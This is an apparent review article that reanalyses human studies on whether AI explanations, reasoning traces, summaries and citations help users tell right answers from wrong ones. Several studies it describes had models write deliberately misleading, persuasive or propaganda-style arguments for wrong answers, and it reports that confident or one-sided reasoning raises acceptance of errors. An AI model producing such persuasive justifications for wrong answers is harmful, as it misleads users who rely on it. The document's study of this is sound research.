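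This study is small, and other experiments had conflicting results. In the 2024 study of explanation styles, for instance, people shown examples gave up more of their own correct answers. The effect of examples may depend largely on whether they reveal the system's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' data, the AI had misjudged both of the similar people shown as examples in 23 of the 78 cases where it was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases. In the other 55 cases where the AI was wrong, the examples gave no such clear warning, and participants answered correctly in only 14.

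## What happens when the model argues for its own answer in prose?

Chatbots usually explain an answer with a paragraph of reasons rather than by highlighting words. The paragraph gives readers facts and steps to check, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. In most of the experiments on such paragraphs published in 2025 and 2026, people became more willing to believe wrong answers. In one experiment, on logic questions, people made far better decisions.

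### Factual questions that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. People agreed with 33 of the right replies and 9 of the wrong ones. They were about as confident in both situations, averaging 6.15 out of 7 when they followed a wrong answer and 5.97 when they followed a right one.

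Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same answer as before. Contradictions sometimes made people wary, as when ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted twice. Checking sources also helped. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at its sources.

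Nine of the 16 participants thought the reasons ChatGPT gave at least partly described how it had reached the answer, especially when it wrote out steps or gave links. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea outright.

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions with access to replies from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Each reply was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Each person saw each of the eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers didn't tell participants this or whether their own answers were correct. To get an argument for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct.

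| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 32 two-choice questions from facts in two *National Geographic Kids* books, had 50 people answer them unaided, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Participants were therefore likely to need Theta's help. But random guessing would get about half right, so people's hunches tended to favour the wrong answer even before they read an argument for it. People who know something about a subject might use explanations differently.

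The safest reading of Kim and colleagues' results is that explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. That gap is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases, and acceptance of wrong answers was already so high that it had less room to rise. With links, explanations raised acceptance slightly more for wrong answers (8.7 points) than for right ones (6.5).

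People also rated how well Theta justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, but only 28 percent did when it included one.

Links were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants also wrote that they distrusted answers without links, which could help explain why links affected people who didn't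 open them. The study's links were all real and mostly accurate, so we can learn little from it about fake or inaccurate links.

Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the system is right. If $a$ is the system's accuracy, the explanation increases the number of correct decisions when

$$6.5\,a > 8.7\,(1-a)$$

which is the case when $a$ is above about 0.57. With a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, people who behaved like these participants would make 74 percent correct decisions with explanations and links, and 69 percent with links alone. Those who had explanations would also accept 77 percent of the chatbot's errors instead of 68. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, so these figures are a reason for caution about carrying the result over to much better systems, where people probably accept more to begin with.

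Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. In another, the answer was that skin contains more water than lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't, so some readers evidently check the reasons against the answer. However, the researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the comparison is also between different questions, and the three wrong answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

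### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with LSAT logic questions, which Bansal's team had also used. Cohen's team tested 80 STEM students in four groups of 20. Every student saw an AI's answers, 60 percent of which were right.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
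| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% |

Accepting every answer would have scored 60 percent, so people cannot have reached 72.5 percent just by deferring to the AI more often. Even if they accepted all of its right answers, the other 12.5 points had to come from the 40 percent that were wrong, so they corrected at least 31 percent of its errors. They corrected fewer than half, so they must have accepted at least 87.5 percent of the right answers, up from 62.5 percent in the group that saw only the AI's answers. That group had already corrected 27.5 percent of the errors, so most of the improvement came from accepting more right answers.

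A difference of 24 points is unlikely to be chance, even with 20 people in a group, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error is roughly 9 points in either direction if the answers are independent, and wider if some students were better at logic than others. The study also had no group without AI help. The students might have scored well alone, in which case ChatGPT-5's explanations partly offset the harm of seeing a mediocre AI's answers.

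The paper reports the same value, H(3) = 22.30, for its tests of whether the groups differed in accuracy and in correcting errors. Two different measures would hardly ever produce the same value to two decimal places, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. A rough chi-square test on the published percentages gives about 33 for accuracy and about 7 for error correction, where anything above 7.8 would be statistically significant. These figures still support the gain in accuracy, but the evidence that the groups differed in correcting errors is weaker than the paper suggests.

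Students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer than the experts'. They made much better use of the AI but didn't report measurably more trust in it.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people look at a grid of shapes and pick the one that completes the pattern. In the three-step study, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. A second study gave separate groups different kinds of help, and the group with explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected the fewest errors. No kind of help was clearly better than the answer alone. The researchers picked the ten puzzles separately for each kind of help, so differences between the groups may partly reflect the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help because readers have to turn sentences about shapes back into a picture, whereas an LSAT question is already in words.

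### False headlines and common sense

In both of these experiments people had to choose an answer. Two others measured how far an argument moves what people believe.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. The researchers produced misleading explanations by having GPT-3 complete "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones. "Deceptive" therefore describes the text, not any intention in the model. The method is similar to the one that produced Theta's wrong answers.

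A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% in each case.

The paper's title refers to its further finding that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when the AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the misleading explanations may have been more novel or emotional.

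The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the misleading explanation for it was invalid than when it was valid, a drop about as large as the increase in belief that explanations had produced. With true headlines, validity made no measurable difference.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably more resistant to misleading explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading such an explanation. People with more trust in AI were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict given without reasons. But trust did not predict how much adding reasons increased the verdict's effect, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the people most open to a bad argument.

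GPT-3 is a very old model, and the researchers used an automatic ranking to select its better explanations, which they then checked by hand. Few people can judge a surprising headline from what they already know, which might also seem to explain the results. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions that almost anyone can judge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. The argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share one.

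The researchers took 100 questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general common sense, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They gathered 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages their results for the two collections.

| What people read with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
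|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

An argument in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues think this happens because people don't normally argue for the obvious. A reader who sees an argument that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may start to wonder what is wrong with that answer. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers, the closest measure here of how well readers told them apart, shrank by more than two fifths. Arguments against an answer had larger effects than arguments for it, and reading both did not restore the gap.

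The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study with different raters, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the change. For the questions about social situations, the overall change in ratings with favourable arguments was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.069). On average, people still rated right answers higher than wrong ones, whatever they had read. They did not have to accept or reject any of the answers.

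### Predictions that no argument can settle

Many AI systems make predictions about people, and users can't work out the right answer to these just by reading carefully. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations for two such tasks. One was to use details such as study time, absences and parents' education to predict whether a student would pass a class. The other was to predict income from the same kind of census records that Zhang's team used. GPT-4o was right in about two thirds of the student cases and three quarters of the income cases.

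The 320 participants, in groups of 40, saw a prediction either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4o simply to explain its prediction for the neutral kind, and to use "a persuasive style" or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the other two. One case described a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week and had reported capital gains of about $32,000. The neutral explanation went through these facts one by one and acknowledged that her hours were short. The propaganda version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and presented the short hours as a strategic choice.

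None of the explanations measurably changed how often people were right, but they did change how often people followthe AI. The neutral style increased this the most. The increase with the persuasive style was not quite significant, and with propaganda it was smaller still, perhaps because readers found the style ridiculous. This is awkward for designers because most chatbots write in the neutral style.

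Explanations led people to follow a fairly accurate AI more often but did not make them more accurate. When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that people who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, people followed more of both, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions, and in some groups larger. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result fits the task. Every explanation draws on facts that people could already see in a table, and none of those facts shows whether this particular manager earned over the threshold, so GPT-4o can write an equally sensible paragraph for "yes" and for "no".

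After each of their twenty decisions, participants also learned whether they had been right. This feedback could have made them warier of the explanations, but any benefit was evidently too small to show in their scores.

### Why the logic questions came out differently

The choice of comparison can't account for much of the disagreement. The logic, headline, prediction and Theta experiments all compared explanations with the answer alone, which separates the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer. The starting points did differ. Students who saw only the AI's answers to the LSAT questions scored 48.5 percent, while the AI scored 60, so they could have gained 11.5 points by accepting every answer. That is nearly half of the improvement, and explaining the rest requires an account of how people caught errors.

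The most natural explanation is that an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check an argument about it without leaving the page. When ChatGPT-5 misreads a premise, they can compare its reading with the original. Someone checking a figure for the water content of skin has to know it already or click a link, and someone predicting a stranger's income can't check at all. In the less successful experiments, too, people resisted best when the fault was visible in the text, as with Theta's contradictions and GPT-3's invalid arguments. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well justifications help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving scores on it requires outside information suited to the subject. LSAT questions may be an exception because they already contain the information readers need.

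But being able to check is not enough. The expert-written explanations were also for LSAT questions, and they brought a gain of only 7 points, too small to be sure of with 20 people per group. Bansal's team had used the same expert texts with much larger groups and found no reliable gain over a confidence score. The common-sense questions also needed no outside facts, yet arguments still made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against the source document. Explanations from a language model made the checking faster, but they also increased reliance on the AI and led people to miss errors.

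The difference between words and pictures might be why explanations helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles. It can't account for the other results, because the questions to Theta, the headlines and the common-sense questions were all in words.

The model could matter more, because ChatGPT-5 was the newest model that wrote explanations for these experiments and may write clearer reasons than GPT-3 or GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to the later models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared the texts using automatic measures of tone and persuasiveness, and found broadly similar patterns. They therefore don't expect newer models to change their result. But these measures only describe the prose, and a text could be easier to check without being more persuasive. None of the experiments changed only the model.

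The explanations also differed in what they covered. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about *each* answer choice, including how it related to the argument, and to give its confidence in that choice. Cohen and colleagues showed students the explanations unedited, so the students probably read comments on all four options. A student who was inclined towards option C when the AI had chosen B could read ChatGPT-5's comments on C and decide whether they gave a good reason to reject it. Theta's replies and GPT-3's reasons defended a single answer, so someone who read GPT-3's argument for a false headline was given no argument against it.

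Seeing arguments for both sides did little to help people judge the common-sense answers, but GPT-4o had written each argument to be as convincing as possible, which is a different task from assessing four options in turn. If covering all four options is what helped in the LSAT experiment, then the best result for prose explanations comes from one in which the model barely argued for its own answer. Repeating that experiment with an extra group that reads only ChatGPT-5's comment on the option it chose would test whether the coverage helped.

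## Does seeing the model's reasoning help users judge the answer?

Developers train models to write a reasoning trace before answering mainly to improve the answers, whereas a model that argues for an answer writes for a reader. The trace may contain doubts, dead ends and corrections that a finished argument would leave out, and these could warn users that an answer is unreliable. Even a trace that is not fully faithful could help in this way, as long as readers can see its mistakes and those mistakes are related to whether the answer is right.

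Users can see this reasoning in three main forms. Palod and colleagues reproduce the first two for an exam problem that asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

In the full trace, DeepSeek-R1 uses a symmetry to remove the exponential, checks repeatedly that the symmetry applies, integrates by parts, reaches $\pi^2/4 - 2$ and finishes with notes about the output format. The reasoning summary, two short paragraphs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from that trace, names the method and gives the result but skips the integration, so a reader can't check the step where a mistake is most likely. The third form, a structured display, divides the reasoning into labelled parts, such as a plan and its execution. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of full traces.

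### Exam problems that most users could not solve

Palod and colleagues compared five displays, with 25 people in each group. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw either the full trace, the summary, a one-sided justification, or arguments for and against the answer. A second DeepSeek model wrote the justifications and the paired arguments after the answers had been generated, with a limit of 250 words per argument. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to the entrance-exam problems. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

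The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They say only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their own tables allow a check. They report recall, which here is the acceptance rate for right answers, $r$, and precision $P$, the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half the answers were right, $P = r/(r+w)$, so the acceptance rate for wrong answers is

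$$w = r\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For the full trace, this gives $76.0 \times 0.421/0.579 = 55.3$ percent. The same calculation for each display gives:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Precision | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 7.5 points |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 20.7 points |
| Summary | 64.6% | 55.4% | 52.0% | 12.6 points |
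| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% | 16.5 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

These figures don't support the conclusion about traces. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and discrimination was as high as with the arguments for and against. Another table in the paper puts acceptance of wrong answers at 54.0 percent with traces and 54.2 percent without. The two tables differ slightly, perhaps because one leaves out a participant or two per group. The summary also moved both rates in the right direction, by smaller amounts, so the arguments for and against were not the only display to do so. The conclusion fits the one-sided justifications best, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers the most, but even they raised acceptance of right answers by more than they did for wrong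 ones.

The paper's introduction also reports that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the results, however, false trust was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3 percent).

The arguments for and against differed in lowering acceptance of wrong answers, by about 6.5 points. Compared with the full trace, they also lowered acceptance of right answers. The two effects cancel out when half the answers are wrong, but not when the model is more accurate. If a model were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would make 73 percent correct decisions with full traces and 66 percent with arguments for and against. With the arguments, they would reject about nine more right answers for every extra wrong answer they rejected.

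Groups of 25 people are too small for us to be confident that these differences are real. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is then about 13 or 14 points, and probably wider, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The 15-point rise with full traces is barely outside that margin. The 6.5-point drop with arguments for and against is well inside it, and so is the gap between those arguments and the one-sided justifications. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in their results. They would have needed roughly 230 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6.5-point drop.

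### Arguments for and against

The model's answer to the integral was correct, so the argument against it could only list mistakes that someone might have made, such as misapplying the symmetry or forgetting a factor of one half. The list doesn't help readers who can't do the integral, because they can't tell whether any of these mistakes occurred, and other readers don't need it.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The share of correct judgements depended on this:

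| Display | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The numbers in the first column come from very few answers, but they are consistent with the finding by Palta and colleagues that arguments on both sides made obviously right answers look less plausible. The two experiments suggest that arguments for and against are most useful to someone who understands the problem but has no firm view of the answer. Palod and colleagues also recommend them for people who cannot solve the problem, but for that group the full trace did slightly better and had lower false trust (43.9 percent against 45.9).

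People's impressions of the traces were strongly related to whether they accepted the answers. They accepted 87 percent of answers when they said a full trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36 percent when they said it had not. The published figures imply that 45 percent of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56 percent of those with unhelpful ones. People may have treated an unhelpful trace as a stronger warning than it was. They may also have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer, since they rated the trace after judging the answer.

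### Logic problems that users could attempt themselves

A much larger experiment had a different result. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 559 people on ten LSAT-style problems, with a chatbot beside the questions. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the chatbot got exactly half of them right, which meant that anyone who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10.

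| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not measurably change performance. The study was large enough for this null result to be informative. With almost 190 people in each group, the margin of error around the difference of 0.07 is about 0.3, so summaries probably lowered scores by no more than 0.4 of a problem and raised them by no more than about 0.2. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that both summaries and full traces would improve scores.

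Full traces lowered the average score by 0.72, far more than chance would explain. But they differed from the other displays in two ways besides length. GPT-5 answered the questions for the first two groups. Because OpenAI doesn't release its full traces, the third group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Although the researchers had matched the two models for accuracy, the smaller one may well write less clearly. The other difference was the button, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped because it gave people time to form their own view before they saw the answer. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it. The safest conclusion is that showing a small model's trace in this way lowered scores.

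In their comments, about 35 percent of participants who saw full traces described mainly following the chatbot, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw summaries. The full-trace group was also less likely to report working out an answer first and then comparing it with the model's (21 percent versus 29 percent). One in ten people in that group complained that the traces were long or confusing, and one person reported asking the chatbot to "dumb it down".

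Neither the summaries nor the full traces helped people judge their own work. On average, people overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems with answers only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The full-trace group overestimated more because they solved fewer problems, not because they thought they had solved more. Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their real scores (correlations of about 0.1).

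Full traces went with the joint-best judgements in the entrance-exam experiment but the worst performance in the LSAT experiment, probably because the participants differed in what they could do without help. Every group in the LSAT experiment beat the model's score of 5, so a long trace could replace useful reasoning of their own. Most people facing the entrance-exam problems had little such reasoning to lose. The experiments also used different models to write the traces and set different tasks, with one set of participants judging a given answer and the other producing one. The type of question alone can't explain the harm in the LSAT experiment, because Cohen and colleagues found gains from short comments on every answer option.

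### Plans, subproblems and diagrams

A long trace might be easier to check if the reasoning were better organised. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems by answering directly, by writing plain steps, by making a plan and then carrying it out, by splitting the problem into subproblems, and by filling in a reusable template. In the sixth format, it solved each problem several times and people saw the solution that won the majority vote. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

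Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors. Each saw one problem in all six formats, some flawed and some clean. At the end, they chose the format they preferred overall:

| Format | Preferred by | Located the planted error | False alarms on clean solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
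| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plan was the most popular format but among the worst for locating errors. Lim and colleagues see a mismatch between what people like and what helps them, and report that the popular structured formats also produced more false alarms.

The result about locating errors is the stronger of the two. Each format probably had around 20 flawed solutions, and a gap of 38 points between plain steps and plans is unlikely to be chance even with so few. A sound plan may reassure readers and draw their attention away from the execution. But structure alone can't explain the gap, because readers located errors nearly as well with subproblems as with plain steps. The false-alarm rates are too uncertain to rank the formats. Since each person judged each format only once, 20.8 and 7.7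 percent probably represent five people and two people.

The mismatch is also smaller than it sounds, because the plan beat plain steps as the overall favourite by only 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, participants most often chose plain steps (16 of 50). Their opinions were therefore a better guide than their overall favourite suggests.

After reading one or two error-free solutions, these participants knew what the answer should be, which must have made an error in the next version easier to spot. The formats appeared in random order, so this advantage shouldn't favour any one of them, but a chatbot user who sees only one solution would probably do worse with all six.

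In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) found that people detected more errors when the reasoning was presented in structured displays they could interact with. In a study of mathematical problems with 125 participants, people detected 73.5 percent of errors with ordinary step-by-step text, 80.6 percent with an interactive version of the text, 82.5 percent with an interactive program and 85.6 percent with an interactive graph. More than half of the total gain came with the interactive text, so being able to work through the steps may matter more than whether they form a list or a graph.

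### Flaws in the reasoning that readers miss

It is also easy to check a short calculation for one planted error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied a harder case, moral judgement. They showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning had no errors, but in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

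People flagged 69 percent of the contradictions and 66 percent of the invented details, but only 39 percent of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the clean reasoning. Missing steps are hard to notice because readers have no faulty statement to object to. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered explanations from six models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations. Some of these gaps are harmless, since people leave out obvious steps too, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have considered the gaps harmless.

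A further breakdown in the paper's appendix shows how much the verdict affected people's view of the reasoning. Half the verdicts agreed with the label in the collection of scenarios and half contradicted it. The table gives the share of people who reported an error:

| Reasoning | Verdict agreed with the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
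| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict looked wrong, people were readier to report an error but hardly better at finding one. They flagged more of the real errors, but they also raised far more false alarms. When the rate of false alarms on clean reasoning is subtracted, detection of contradictions is 51 points in the first column and 55 in the second, and detection of missing steps is 27 and 21. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that users will check the reasoning to judge the answer, because many of them seem to judge the reasoning by whether the answer looks right.

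People who missed a planted flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read reasoning without one (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who reported an error averaged 1.99. Those who reported an error may have trusted the system less partly because they disliked its verdict, so the comparison doesn't prove that noticing a flaw lowers trust.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the reasoning behind simple factual answers. In one example, the question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer was "No". The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and ended with the same "No". The 68 participants accepted 94 percent of answers with correct reasoning and 86 percent of answers with flawed reasoning.

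That drop shows that some people read the reasoning and reacted to it. It doesn't show that reasoning helps people reject wrong answers, because the flaw left the answer unchanged. Someone who rejected the correct "No" about Miami had good reason to distrust the explanation but still made the wrong decision. Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but they had no group without access to reasoning.

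### Confident wording and timing

Sun and colleagues also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt about it. People accepted 96 percent of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91 percent when there was no such sentence and 84 percent when it expressed doubt. The 12-point difference between certainty and doubt was larger than the effect of the planted flaws, although the sentence had no connection to whether the reasoning was correct.

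In the moral scenarios, Park and colleagues varied single words, using "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "clear" in others. Confident wording made readers less critical but did not raise their reported trust in the system. They reported an error in 47.0 percent of cases with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording, while their average trust was 2.70 in both. These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop may be a fall in false alarms.

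The timing of the display made no measurable difference in Sun's experiment. Participants accepted 89 percent of answers when they saw the reasoning at once, 95 percent when it appeared after a short delay, and 88 percent when they had to press a button to see it. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The comparison also doesn't show whether people should see the reasoning before the answer, as they did with the full traces in the LSAT experiment.

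### When the user knows something the model does not

In the experiments so far, the user and the model mostly worked from the same information. In real decisions, the user often knows more about the case. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, recreated this situation in a hiring task with 752 people. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then predicted the outcome for 40 new candidates. For the first 20, both they and the AI had each candidate's scores for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other scores in the formula that decided who was hired. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

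For every candidate, people made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final one. A third of them saw no reasoning, a third saw one paragraph and a third saw three. The final decisions agreed with the AI this often:

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
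| Gain in accuracy with extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI less often once they had the personality score, and they became much more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning kept its recommendation about 4 percentage points more often than those who did not, and they gained less from the extra score. Adding a second and third paragraph of reasoning hardly changed agreement, so a shorter explanation would not have avoided the effect.

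Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning crowds out human knowledge. The difference in accuracy gains is statistically significant, but the gains are measured from the first phase to the second. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was usually wise. That left them less room to improve, which may explain some of the difference. The agreement rates are more direct evidence, though they don't separate the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

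The three-paragraph reasoning in this experiment was also a rewrite of a raw trace. The researchers took the original trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and prompted a model to write three reasons for the final decision, phrased as if it were still thinking. The result is closer to a one-sided justification in the style of a trace. The experiment is therefore quite informative about polished accounts of "thinking" that always lead smoothly to the answer, but less so about full traces, which include doubts and dead ends.

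### Effects that recur and effects that rest on one study

The clearest recurring effect is that people who see the reasoning become more willing to go along with the system. They trusted it more in the LSAT experiment, agreed with it more in the hiring task and accepted its answers to the exam problems more often, at least when shown full traces. The three tasks used different measures, and the increases were modest in all of them.

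The studies do not consistently find that seeing the model's reasoning improves users' judgement. The LSAT experiment is the best evidence on summaries, because it was large and used the same model with and without them. On the exam problems, 56.2 percent of judgements were correct with summaries and 53.8 percent without, a difference small enough to be chance. The evidence on full traces conflicts. A small study found a possible benefit, while a larger one found clear harm but also changed the model. Confident endings and confident words both made people less critical, in two quite different study designs, though only one study found a change in reported trust.

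The other findings should be replicated before anyone designs a product around them. Only the small exam-problem study suggests that seeing arguments for and against an answer leads users to accept fewer wrong ones, and only the hiring task tests whether the model's reasoning competes with the user's own information. The poor result for plans comes from 50 people who saw the same problem six times. The interactive graph is a reason not to give up on structured displays in general.

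A company that shows summaries could reasonably keep them, since they barely reduced users' accuracy in the LSAT experiment and people seem to like them. But it has no good reason to treat them as a safeguard against wrong answers, and it should expect users to trust the system somewhat more with summaries than without them.

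## Do citations and retrieved evidence help users judge an answer?

A citation points to a source outside the model that the user can check. The paragraph about Brazil's population and the three links below it both support the chatbot's "No", but the same model wrote the answer and the paragraph, so a mistake in one can easily carry over to the other. The population figure in the CIA World Factbook stays the same whatever the model writes. A citation also doesn't need to describe how the model reached its answer, because a linked page with the right figures answers the question even if the model guessed.

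All of this depends on the link leading to a page that supports the claim, and on somebody reading that page.

### How a claim gets its citation

Most chatbots that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. The model turns the user's question into short search queries, a search engine returns matching pages or passages, and the system adds their text to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer using this text and what it learned in training, and attaches links to some of its sentences.

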